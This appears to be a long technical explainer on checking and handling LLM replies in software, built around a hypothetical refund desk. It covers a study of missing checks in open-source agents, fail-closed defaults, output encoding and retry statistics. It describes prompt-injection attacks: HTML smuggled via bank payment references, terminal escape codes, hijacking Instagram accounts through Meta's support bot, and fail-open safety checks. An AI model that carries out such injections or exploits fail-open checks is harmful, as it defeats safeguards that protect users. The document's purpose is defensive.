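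The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. "United States" scores zero where the correct answer says "American", and so do the right items in the wrong order. A softer score that gives credit for shared words puts GLM-4.7 at 88.4% on text. On the meetings, though, the best softer score is only 46.4%, so wording is unlikely to explain most of the errors there. The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could, and the companies have released stronger models since. (The table of results includes the researchers' own model, which did not have the best value accuracy on any source.)

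A refund message is much shorter than a meeting, and the refund schema has only three fields, so the desk's error rate should be lower. But amounts taken from scanned receipts or phone calls should be wrong more often than amounts taken from typed messages, and real transcription would add further errors.

### What programs check and what they miss

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so reading the code cannot reveal it. Someone first has to work out what the program ought to check. Weng and colleagues did this for 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, using four AI agents that worked separately:

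1. One agent read the code around a call and described what the call had to achieve. Each statement had to remain true if a programmer replaced the prompt format, the parser and the existing checks.
2. A second agent saw only this description and listed the rules the call needed. It could include a rule only if it could describe a failure that would happen without it, and only if the rule would not reject a legitimate reply or repeat another rule.
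3. A third agent saw only the code and listed the rules that the program contained.
4. A fourth agent compared the two lists.

For the refund desk, the description might be "decide whether a customer gets a refund and how much the program pays". The second agent could conclude from this that no refund may exceed the price paid, even if the shop's programmers had never thought of that rule. Someone who had read the code first might have overlooked it too.

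Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, some of it in full and some in samples, and made 17,428 judgments. Their agreement on the steps ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

The replies at these call sites contained 917 separate outputs, and 48% of those outputs either determined which operations ran next or ran as code themselves. Among those, 73% went only to the program or to other models, so no user saw them before they took effect.

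At 82% of call sites, the code checked something both before and after the call. But only 26 of the 492 call sites that could be scored (5.3%) satisfied their whole contract. The median call site satisfied a third of its contract.

Weng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that programs more often check that a reply parses than that its content is acceptable. Among the rules applied after a call, 557 extracted or cleaned up part of the reply and 479 handled errors or retries, while only 114 compared a value with a list or a range.

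The programs had no check for 67% of the rules in their prompts. Code could easily have checked 268 of these rules, because they concerned only the form of the reply. The prompt in TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, requires at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

### From missing checks to working exploits

The 5.3% figure makes the systems sound more dangerous than the rest of the study does, because a single gap disqualifies a call site even if the program enforces the rule in most cases. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 gaps through the code and ruled out 83% as security risks, often because the gap arose before there was a reply or because a later check stopped the bad value. But they also ruled out gaps that only caused a failed run or a worse result, which a shop might still care about.

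That left 290 exploitable gaps. For 114 of them, adding the missing rule would block or narrow the attack. These 114 gaps came from 60 distinct faults, which the researchers call mechanisms. They tried to trigger 58 of the mechanisms with a real model, using up to ten versions of the input for each; the other two needed no model. In total, they triggered 38 of the 60.

Some of the faults occurred without an attacker. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, has a model choose a tool from a list of candidates. When the list was empty in the test, the model invented an identifier that happened to belong to a real tool in the full catalogue, and JARVIS accepted it, in all five runs.

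Another system, the browser agent Skyvern, had the right check. Its policy engine denied the click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision, so the check had no effect.

The other 22 mechanisms failed to trigger, but rarely because a check worked. In 15 of them, the model or the service running it declined to produce the harmful value. A developer who changes models could therefore make such an attack possible without changing any code.

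The researchers then wrote a patch of 1 to 366 lines for each of the 38 mechanisms that enforced the missing rule. The original exploit failed against all 38 patches, and a variant failed against 35. The patches closed 23 of the mechanisms completely. Many of the rest needed either a stronger sandbox or a judgment about meaning that a simple code rule cannot make. Labelling untrusted text in the prompt was less dependable. The label removed the effect in one of the two mechanisms that had an effect to remove, and changed nothing in the other.

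The first agent had to read the code, so it could have carried some of the code's assumptions into the description. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but leaving those out changed the share of unmet rules by less than one percentage point. Other analysts might still list different rules, and commercial systems may have better or worse checks than open-source ones. The trigger tests ran every system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of its usual model. They show that a fault can occur, but not how often it would.

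### Comparing the reply with records

The refund desk's missing check is short:

```python
def check_refund(reply, order, customer_id):
    if reply["decision"] != "approve":
        return
    if order.customer_id != customer_id:
        raise ValueError("another customer's order")
    amount = reply["amount_cents"]
    if amount is None or amount == 0:
        raise ValueError("approval without an amount")
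    if amount > order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents:
        raise ValueError("more than the customer can get back")
```

The program takes `customer_id` from the login session and `order` from the shop's database. Neither comes from the model's reply or the customer's message, so a customer cannot change either one by influencing the reply. For the kettle, 4,200 is greater than 3,000 − 0, so the function raises an error.

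An amount above 3,000 is a sign that the model misunderstood the claim, so its approval may be wrong too. The program should therefore not lower the amount to 3,000 and pay that.

Suppose two replies about the same $30 order arrive together, and each approves a $20 refund. If the program checks both before recording either refund, both pass and the shop pays $40. The program should lock the order while it checks and records each refund, so that it checks the second against the updated balance.

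A check can use stored data and still test the wrong condition. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who paid with a gift card wants the refund on a Mastercard. The card is a valid payment method in the customer's profile, so a general check passes. A second rule looks up how the customer paid for this particular order and blocks the refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. It has the program query the shop's data directly, because the order details may not appear in the agent's earlier tool calls.

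Storing text in a company's system does not make it reliable. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support ticket in the company's system includes a comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. A program should check for such an agreement in a field that only staff can fill in.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows the same distinction in two sets of rules. The rules for a shop use the payment method stored with each order. Some of the rules for an airline instead use the passenger's stated reason for cancelling, so they can check that the reason is acceptable but not that it is true.

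The refund desk has this problem with the kettle because the shop's database doesn't show whether it arrived broken. The shop could wait until its warehouse has received the kettle and recorded its condition. For cheap items, it may prefer to believe the customer and limit how much each account can claim in a year.

Checks can also be wrong, and a faulty one can reject honest customers' requests. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model writes code that computes the facts a policy depends on, and the code runs before a customer-service agent changes the database. The model then reviews logged calls that the code flagged and fixes any mistakes in the code, such as misreading a field or using a result that later information had replaced. A developer can do much the same by running a new check on last month's legitimate refunds and examining every rejection.

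### Narrowing what the model can decide

Checking that the chosen tool existed would not have caught JARVIS's error, because the identifiers the model invented belonged to real tools. JARVIS's code needed to compare the choice with the list it had offered in that request. Suppose the refund desk adds an order number to its schema and shows the model the customer's three latest orders. The program should accept only those three numbers and reject any other, even one that is in the database. If the customer has no orders, the program should not call the model, because there is nothing to choose from.

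The desk can avoid some errors by not asking the model for values the program can work out. Most refunds are for a whole item, so the model could name the item and the program could look up the price paid. The schema would then need no amount for these claims, and the $42 kettle could not cause an overpayment. Partial refunds, such as the cost of a new lid, would still need an amount from the model unless the shop kept a price list for parts.

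The program can also write confirmations itself. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of the agent's tools can issue one. A model might confirm the credit anyway. The program can prevent such false confirmations by sending the customer a fixed message only after the payment provider reports success.

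Some rules are safer when enforced by limiting what the component can do. Weng and colleagues found that only 25% of the rules that needed such a limit had one. Another 40% had a code check instead, and 8% had only a sentence in the prompt. OpenManus, for example, lets its planner delete plans as well as make them.

An attack on Meta's AI support assistant shows how giving a model an unnecessary power can cause harm. According to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026), attackers asked the assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts, which triggered password resets that locked out the owners. Meta says it has fixed the flaw. Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that, according to the attackers, the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a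 second proof of identity such as a texted code.

Checking that the person asking owned the account would have stopped those requests. Even if that check had failed, an assistant that could not change email addresses would still have been safe, which is why the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends limiting privileges. The refund desk's model does not need to change a customer's email address or bank details, or to read other customers' orders, so the shop should not connect it to tools that can.

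### Encoding text for its destination

None of these checks makes the "reason" field safe to display or store. At the refund desk, its text might appear on a web page for staff, in a log that a developer reads in a terminal, and in a database. Each of these treats some characters as instructions. In OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the software-security organisation advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output according to where it will go:

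| Destination | What hostile text can do | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Run as code in the reader's browser | Replace characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as plain text |
| Terminal | Move the cursor, clear the screen or imitate a prompt | Remove control characters or print them in a visible form |
| Database | Change the query that stores it | Send the text separately from the query |

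Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how the security firm tested the AI assistant of the bank it uses. The bank had made the mistake of displaying the assistant's replies on its website as HTML, the language of web pages. The testers sent one-cent transfers with instructions and disguised code in the payment references. When a customer asked the assistant to list the month's transactions, the reply could include the code, which the browser then ran inside the customer's banking session.

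European payment references may not contain angle brackets, which HTML code needs, so the testers wrote abbreviations instead and the model replaced the abbreviations with brackets. A filter that looked for brackets in incoming payments would have found none, so the program has to do the HTML encoding after the model replies. In the recorded demonstration, the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own question, so the transfers alone might not always have worked. The bank fixed the fault two days after the report, and in a retest its replies appeared to be HTML-encoded every time.

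The encoding should be in a single function that every page uses. The developers of GPT Researcher, one of the systems Weng and colleagues studied, had already fixed this kind of flaw in two parts of their interface but missed the chat panel, where code hidden in a table ran in all five test runs.

For terminals, the danger comes from escape codes, sequences of control characters that change what the screen shows. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a December 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the problem with a small program that asked a model to summarise a web page and printed the reply. Instructions in the page made the model produce escape codes that changed the text's colour, moved the cursor and cleared the screen. Another test wrote text to the user's clipboard, which in some terminals could lead to the computer running a command. The program was built for the demonstration,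 but any tool that prints replies unfiltered is open to the same attack.

MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends allowing only printable characters and selected whitespace, such as line breaks. It also suggests removing escape codes from a model's vocabulary, but rates the effect as limited because the model might still assemble a code from several tokens.

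The refund desk has to filter the reason after parsing it, because a filter on the raw reply would miss an escape character written as `\u001b`.

In a database, an ordinary apostrophe can cause trouble. If the program builds a query by pasting in the reason, the apostrophe in "customer's lid" ends the text early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the values separately:

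```python
db.execute("INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, reason) VALUES (?, ?)",
           (order.id, reply["reason"]))
```

Parameters give no protection when the model writes the query itself. In an example from OWASP, a chat feature turns users' requests into queries, and a user asks for one that deletes every table. The refund desk does not need such a feature. A program that does should run the queries through a read-only database account limited to the data the user may see.

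The program should store the reason as parsed and encode the text each time it displays it. If it stored the HTML-encoded version, a developer would see `&quot;` instead of a quotation mark in the terminal, and so would staff on any page that encoded the text again.

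## Choosing what happens when a reply is rejected

When the strict reader or the content check raises an error, the refund program has a customer's message but no usable decision. A program fails closed if it treats every missing, unreadable or invalid reply as no permission to act, and fails open if it allows the action even though it could not complete the check.

If the refund desk fails closed, it pays no refund. It should not send the customer a denial either, because nobody has decided the claim. The claim stays open until a retry or a member of staff settles it.

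The idea dates back to at least 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure systems. A system that follows this principle refuses access unless defined conditions are met. Massacci quotes their reasoning in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*. A bug in such a system tends to refuse someone who should get in, which people quickly notice, whereas a bug in code that allows access unless a rule forbids it tends to let in someone who should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

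MITRE's *CWE-636*, the entry for failing open in its catalogue of software weaknesses, describes products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary. According to the entry, the usual motive is to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. For example, a network switch normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for, but it may start sending every message to every machine when its table of addresses overflows. An attacker can overflow the table with forged addresses and then read other people's traffic. A check that fails open therefore gives attackers a reason to break it, because they can get past it by causing an error.

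### Two checks that approve by default

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a policy engine that follows rules written by users and administrators. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, a rule can allow a tool call, deny it or require the user's confirmation. A separate, optional check asks a model whether a proposed call complies with a security policy, and the model must choose from the same three verdicts. Weng and colleagues found that five of this check's six return paths allow the call. The code returns "allow" when the reply is empty, when it does not parse and when the request to the model fails, so the check can block a call only if the reply parses. If a tool has no policy, the model judges the call against an empty one.

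Gemini CLI also has two later guards that block a call if a checker raises an error, but they never trigger here because the policy check catches each error first and returns an ordinary "allow". The guards therefore receive the same value whether the model approved the call or never answered.

A corrected version, in simplified Python, is short because it catches nothing:

```python
def check_policy(tool_call, policy):
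    if not policy:
        return "ask_user"
    verdict = parse_verdict(ask_model(tool_call, policy, timeout=10))
    if verdict not in ("allow", "deny", "ask_user"):
        raise ValueError("unknown verdict")
    return verdict
```

`ask_model` should raise an error if the request fails or takes too long, and `parse_verdict` should raise one if the reply is empty or unreadable. These errors now reach the guards, which block the call. If a tool has no policy saying what it may do, the call goes to the user.

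STORM's topic check went wrong in a different place, its handling of unexpected replies. It rejects only replies that begin with "No". An unexpected reply raises no exception, so the code continues to its last line, which returns "Approved". If an exception does occur, the code safely tells the user that the topic is inappropriate.

The corrected version looks for permission instead of looking for an objection:

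```python
if response.strip() == "Yes.":
    return "Approved"
if response.startswith("No"):
    return rejection_message(response)
return "We could not check this topic. Please try again later."
```

This code rejects "Yes" without a full stop. If a new model drops the full stop, the code rejects every topic and users complain the same day. A developer who sees many such replies in the log can add "Yes" to the accepted replies. If a new model wrote "no" in lowercase, the original code would let through every topic the model answered "no" to, and no user would have a reason to complain. The last line also shows users a message that the check failed, whereas STORM's exception handler reports the topic as inappropriate whatever went wrong.

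Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps of this kind, spread over 30 of their 40 systems. Closing the gap would have hindered an attack in only one case, and would not have stopped that attack completely. The number is low partly because they excluded faults that need a non-default setting, which should include Gemini CLI's optional check, and faults that only make a result worse. In another 22 cases, an attack was possible but did not depend on the missing rule, so failing closed cannot replace the content checks.

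### What it costs to fail closed

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a tool that reads what a developer types to a coding agent and tries to stop passwords, customer data and other secrets before they reach the agent's model. A separate model classifies each prompt as allow, block or review, following a policy written in plain language. The tool blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than 10 seconds, the service returns an error, the reply is not valid JSON or the verdict is not one of the three. Park and colleagues argue that blocking is the safer default because the company cannot take back a leaked secret, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer.

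The main test of PolicyGuard did not quite follow the stated rule. The classifier returned valid JSON for 834 of 927 prompts (89.9%), and a fallback parser extracted verdicts from the rest. With those verdicts included, PolicyGuard wrongly stopped 17 of 559 harmless prompts (3.0%) and missed 13 of the 368 it should have stopped.

Under the stated rule, PolicyGuard would have blocked all 93 prompts that got malformed replies. If these were spread evenly over the test, about 56 of them were harmless, and PolicyGuard would have blocked about 13% of harmless prompts. If a check blocks one harmless prompt in eight, developers will probably look for a way around it.

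A program that fails closed thus pays for every reply that breaks the format, so it needs a low failure rate before it can afford a strict rule. Two other models in the same test, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, returned valid JSON every time. With them, the strict rule on parsing would have blocked nothing extra. They stopped fewer of the sensitive prompts, however: 89.7% and 86.4%, compared with 96.5% for the main classifier. Constrained decoding might remove most of the malformed replies without a change of model. (The prompts were synthetic, so the rates in a real company could differ.)

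### A decision table for the refund desk

PolicyGuard responds to every failure in the same way, which suits a check that only has to say yes or no. The refund desk can do better by treating each kind of failure differently. No money moves in any row of this table except the last:

| What happened | Action | Log entry | Retry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service error or timeout | Hold the claim until the service recovers | Error code, time waited | Twice, with growing pauses, then again after recovery |
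| Refusal | Send the claim to staff | Stop reason, text of the refusal | None |
| Truncated reply | Retry, then send to staff | Tokens used, token limit | Once, with a higher limit |
| Parse error | Retry, then send to staff | Raw reply, position of the error | Once, with the error message |
| Schema error | Retry, then send to staff | Raw reply, field and rule broken | Once, with the error message |
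| Failed content check | Send the claim to staff | Reply, order record, rule broken | None |
| Valid reply that passes every check | Pay, deny, ask the customer or send to staff, depending on the decision | Decision, amount, payment reference | None |

A claim can fail in several ways in a row, so the program also needs an overall limit, such as three replies per claim, readable or not. Service errors don't count towards this limit because they affect every claim at once, and staff could not handle all the claims themselves each time the provider has an outage.

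The program doesn't retry after a failed content check because a second attempt could hide the problem. If it told the model that $42 was too much for the $30 kettle, the model might answer with 3000, which would pass the check. The program doesn't retry after a refusal either, because the same message will often produce another refusal, and a member of staff can read the claim in a minute.

Retried replies must pass the same checks as first attempts. Weng and colleagues found 101 cases where a check covered the main path through the code but missed another path. SWE-agent, a coding agent, limits the model to one action per reply, but enforces the limit only when the action arrives as a function call.

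The control flow for all of this fits in one function:

```python
def handle_claim(claim):
    try:
        reply = get_valid_reply(claim, max_replies=3)
        check_refund(reply, claim.order, claim.customer_id)
    except Exception as error:
        log_failure(claim, error)
        hold_or_send_to_staff(claim, error)
        return
    act_on(reply)
```

`get_valid_reply` calls the model, runs the strict reader and applies the retry rules. Catching every exception is acceptable here because the handler logs the error and cannot pay anyone. Programmers often advise against the practice because it can hide bugs.

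`act_on` sits outside the `try` block because a failed payment must be handled differently from a rejected reply. Calling the model again costs a little money, but a payment request that timed out may still have gone through, so repeating it may pay the customer twice. The program should give each refund a unique reference so that the provider can recognise a repeated request.

Failure paths rarely run in normal use, so a bug in one can survive for months. A developer can test them by replacing the model with a short piece of code that times out, returns nothing, stops halfway through the object or writes "aprove". The payment code should not run in any of these tests. The developer can also quickly search the program for exception handlers that return an approval, a check that Weng and colleagues suggest building into code-analysis tools.

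### How much a retry repairs

Suppose the desk receives 100,000 replies and 0.5% of them are unreadable. That makes 500 failures. If each retry fails independently with the same probability, 0.5% of those 500 fail again, which is 2.5. In general, N messages with a failure probability of p leave

N × pᵏ

failures after k attempts. By this formula, a second retry would leave about one failure in every eight million messages.

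The formula assumes that all messages are equally likely to fail. Suppose instead that 100 of the 100,000 always fail, perhaps because they demand a very long reason, and that the other 99,900 fail 0.4% of the time. The first attempt still produces 500 failures, but retries now repair far fewer of them:

| Failures left after | All messages alike | 100 messages always fail |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 500 | 500 |
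| One retry | 2.5 | 102 |
| Two retries | 0.01 | 100 |

If each message keeps its own failure probability from one attempt to the next, the expected number of double failures is N times the average of p². Since

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

the figure of 2.5 is the lowest possible, and any difference between messages raises it. A retry does better only if it changes something, such as the token limit or the information the model has about its mistake. Even that may not be enough, as Claude Haiku 4.5's repeated length errors in Verma's study showed. At temperature zero, an unchanged request is likely to produce much the same reply.

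Failures are not independent when an attacker writes a message that breaks the format every time, and each retry then only adds to the shop's bill. Retries also help an attacker who is after money. Suppose a hostile message produces a valid approval in 1% of attempts and an unreadable reply in the rest. Two retries raise the chance of an approval from 1% to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and a program that retries until it gets a valid reply will eventually get the approval.

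An outage also makes many programs fail at once. If thousands of them retry at the same moment, they can keep an overloaded service from recovering. Lengthening the pause after each failure reduces the load, and adding a random amount to each pause stops the programs from retrying at the same time. UFO, an agent that operates Windows applications, lengthens its pauses after each failure.

Massacci describes what can happen when a retry has no limit. In Lappeenranta, Finland, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection with traffic. This cut the controllers' connection to a remote server, and they rebooted to restore it. The connection was still down after each reboot, so they kept rebooting, which eventually shut off the heat. Residents spent a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall.

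### When the attacker wants a rejection

If a program fails closed, it seems that anyone who can cause a rejection can stop the service. A customer at the refund desk can easily cause one by writing a message that breaks the model's reply. The damage depends on how much work each rejection stops.

MITRE recommends dividing a system so that a failure in one part does not affect the whole. If the desk sends each message to the model in a separate call, a hostile message delays only the attacker's own claim. Putting 20 messages in one prompt and asking for 20 decisions saves money, but one hostile message can then get all 20 rejected. One claim can also block a whole queue if the program puts each failed claim back at the front, because it will process the same claim forever. The retry limit prevents this by moving the claim to staff after its last attempt.

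An attacker may then try to overwhelm the staff. At 10,000 messages a day and a failure rate of 0.5%, staff receive 50 claims, which take two and a half hours to review at three minutes each. An attacker who sends 1,000 broken messages adds 50 hours of work. The shop can limit this by accepting claims only from the customer who placed the order and allowing one open claim per order. The attacker then has to make a purchase for each place in the queue. Staff can also leave accounts with many failed claims until last, as long as they do review them, because an honest customer with an unusual name or a long complaint may also have several failed claims.

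A sudden rise in failures should alert a developer. The cause might be an attack, a new model version or a fault at the provider. Keeping the checks in place means that honest customers are paid late, but relaxing them until the queue clears would put the desk in the same position as MITRE's overflowing switch. An attacker could then get money by sending enough broken messages.

### When blocking does more harm

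Massacci's deeper objection to denying by default is that the 1975 principle assumes a refusal is safe. This holds for access to information, because someone refused a file is no worse off than before. It may not hold when software controls physical things. Massacci's starkest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots of a Boeing 737 Max tried to override software that was acting on faulty sensor data. They could not regain control, and the software put the plane into a dive.

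A US government catalogue of security measures tells organisations to choose whether each system fails open or closed but, as Massacci points out, does not explain how to choose. One method is to compare the expected harm of each error. Let q be the probability that an action would be wrong, given that the check has failed. Blocking is the better default if

q × (harm of a wrong action) > (1 − q) × (harm of a wrong block)

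If a wrong refund costs the shop $50 and making an honest customer wait a day costs it $1 in goodwill, blocking is better whenever q is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. At those odds, a shop would have to be very confident in its customers to pay unexamined claims.

The opposite default is better for reports of dangerous products. Suppose the desk's schema also has a field for complaints that a kettle gave someone an electric shock. If the reply is unreadable, ignoring the possible danger could lead to an injury, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time. The program should therefore alert the safety team whenever this field is missing or invalid. If the reply is unreadable, it should also withhold the payment.

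Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people inside leave in an emergency but doesn't let people outside enter. A developer likewise has to choose the safe state for each action that depends on a reply, because a single default for the whole program may be wrong for some actions.

### Counting unreadable verdicts

Rejected replies also affect measurements, and the effect can be larger than the quantity being measured. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and judge it safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, measured how often the verdict changed, and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they reran the original prompt.

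For Gemini-3-Flash, they had 735 pairs of verdicts to compare, one under the original policy and one under a reworded version. In 153 pairs, the reply to the reworded policy was malformed JSON, even though the software had retried up to twice. An unreadable verdict has neither changed nor stayed the same, so the result depends on what the researchers do with it:

| Treatment of the 153 unreadable pairs | Pairs counted | Rate of changed verdicts above the baseline |
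|---|---|---|
| Count as unchanged | 735 | About 5.8% |
| Leave out | 582 | 7.6% |
| Count as changed | 735 | 26.6% |

The study reports 7.6% and 26.6% as the two ends of a range, but the same data also give a lower rate of 5.8%. The published rates imply about 51 changed verdicts among the readable pairs, which is 6.9% of all 735 pairs, or 5.8% after subtracting the 1.1% baseline. Leaving out the unreadable pairs therefore does not give the lowest possible rate, because it assumes that they would have changed as often as the readable ones.

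The choice also affects the ranking of the judges. The study combines several measures into a reliability score from 0 to 1. Gemini-3-Flash scores 0.41 if the researchers leave out the unreadable pairs and 0.03 if they count them as changes, so it ranks above DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 0.28, only if they leave the pairs out. Both Gemini scores exclude 55 of the original 300 cases, for which the researchers had no baseline because replies to the original policy were unreadable.

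The refund desk can report its own results as a range. If a test has n readable replies, of which k are wrong, and u unreadable ones, the true error rate lies between

k / (n + u) and (k + u) / (n + u)

With 1,000 messages, 20 unreadable replies and 30 wrong decisions, the error rate is between 3.0% and 5.0%. Dropping the unreadable replies would give a single figure, 3.1%, but only by assuming that they would have been wrong as often as the rest. That assumption may well be false, since long or confusing messages are more likely to cause both unreadable replies and wrong decisions.

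For a desk that fails closed, it is more useful to report wrong decisions (3.0%) and claims sent to staff (2.0%) separately. A change to the parser can move claims from one group to the other. If a more tolerant parser cuts unreadable replies from 20 to 5 but raises wrong decisions from 30 to 40, staff handle 15 fewer claims, but the desk makes ten more mistakes, some of them payments. A single accuracy figure that counts unreadable replies as errors would rise from 95.0% to 95.5%, making the change look like an improvement.
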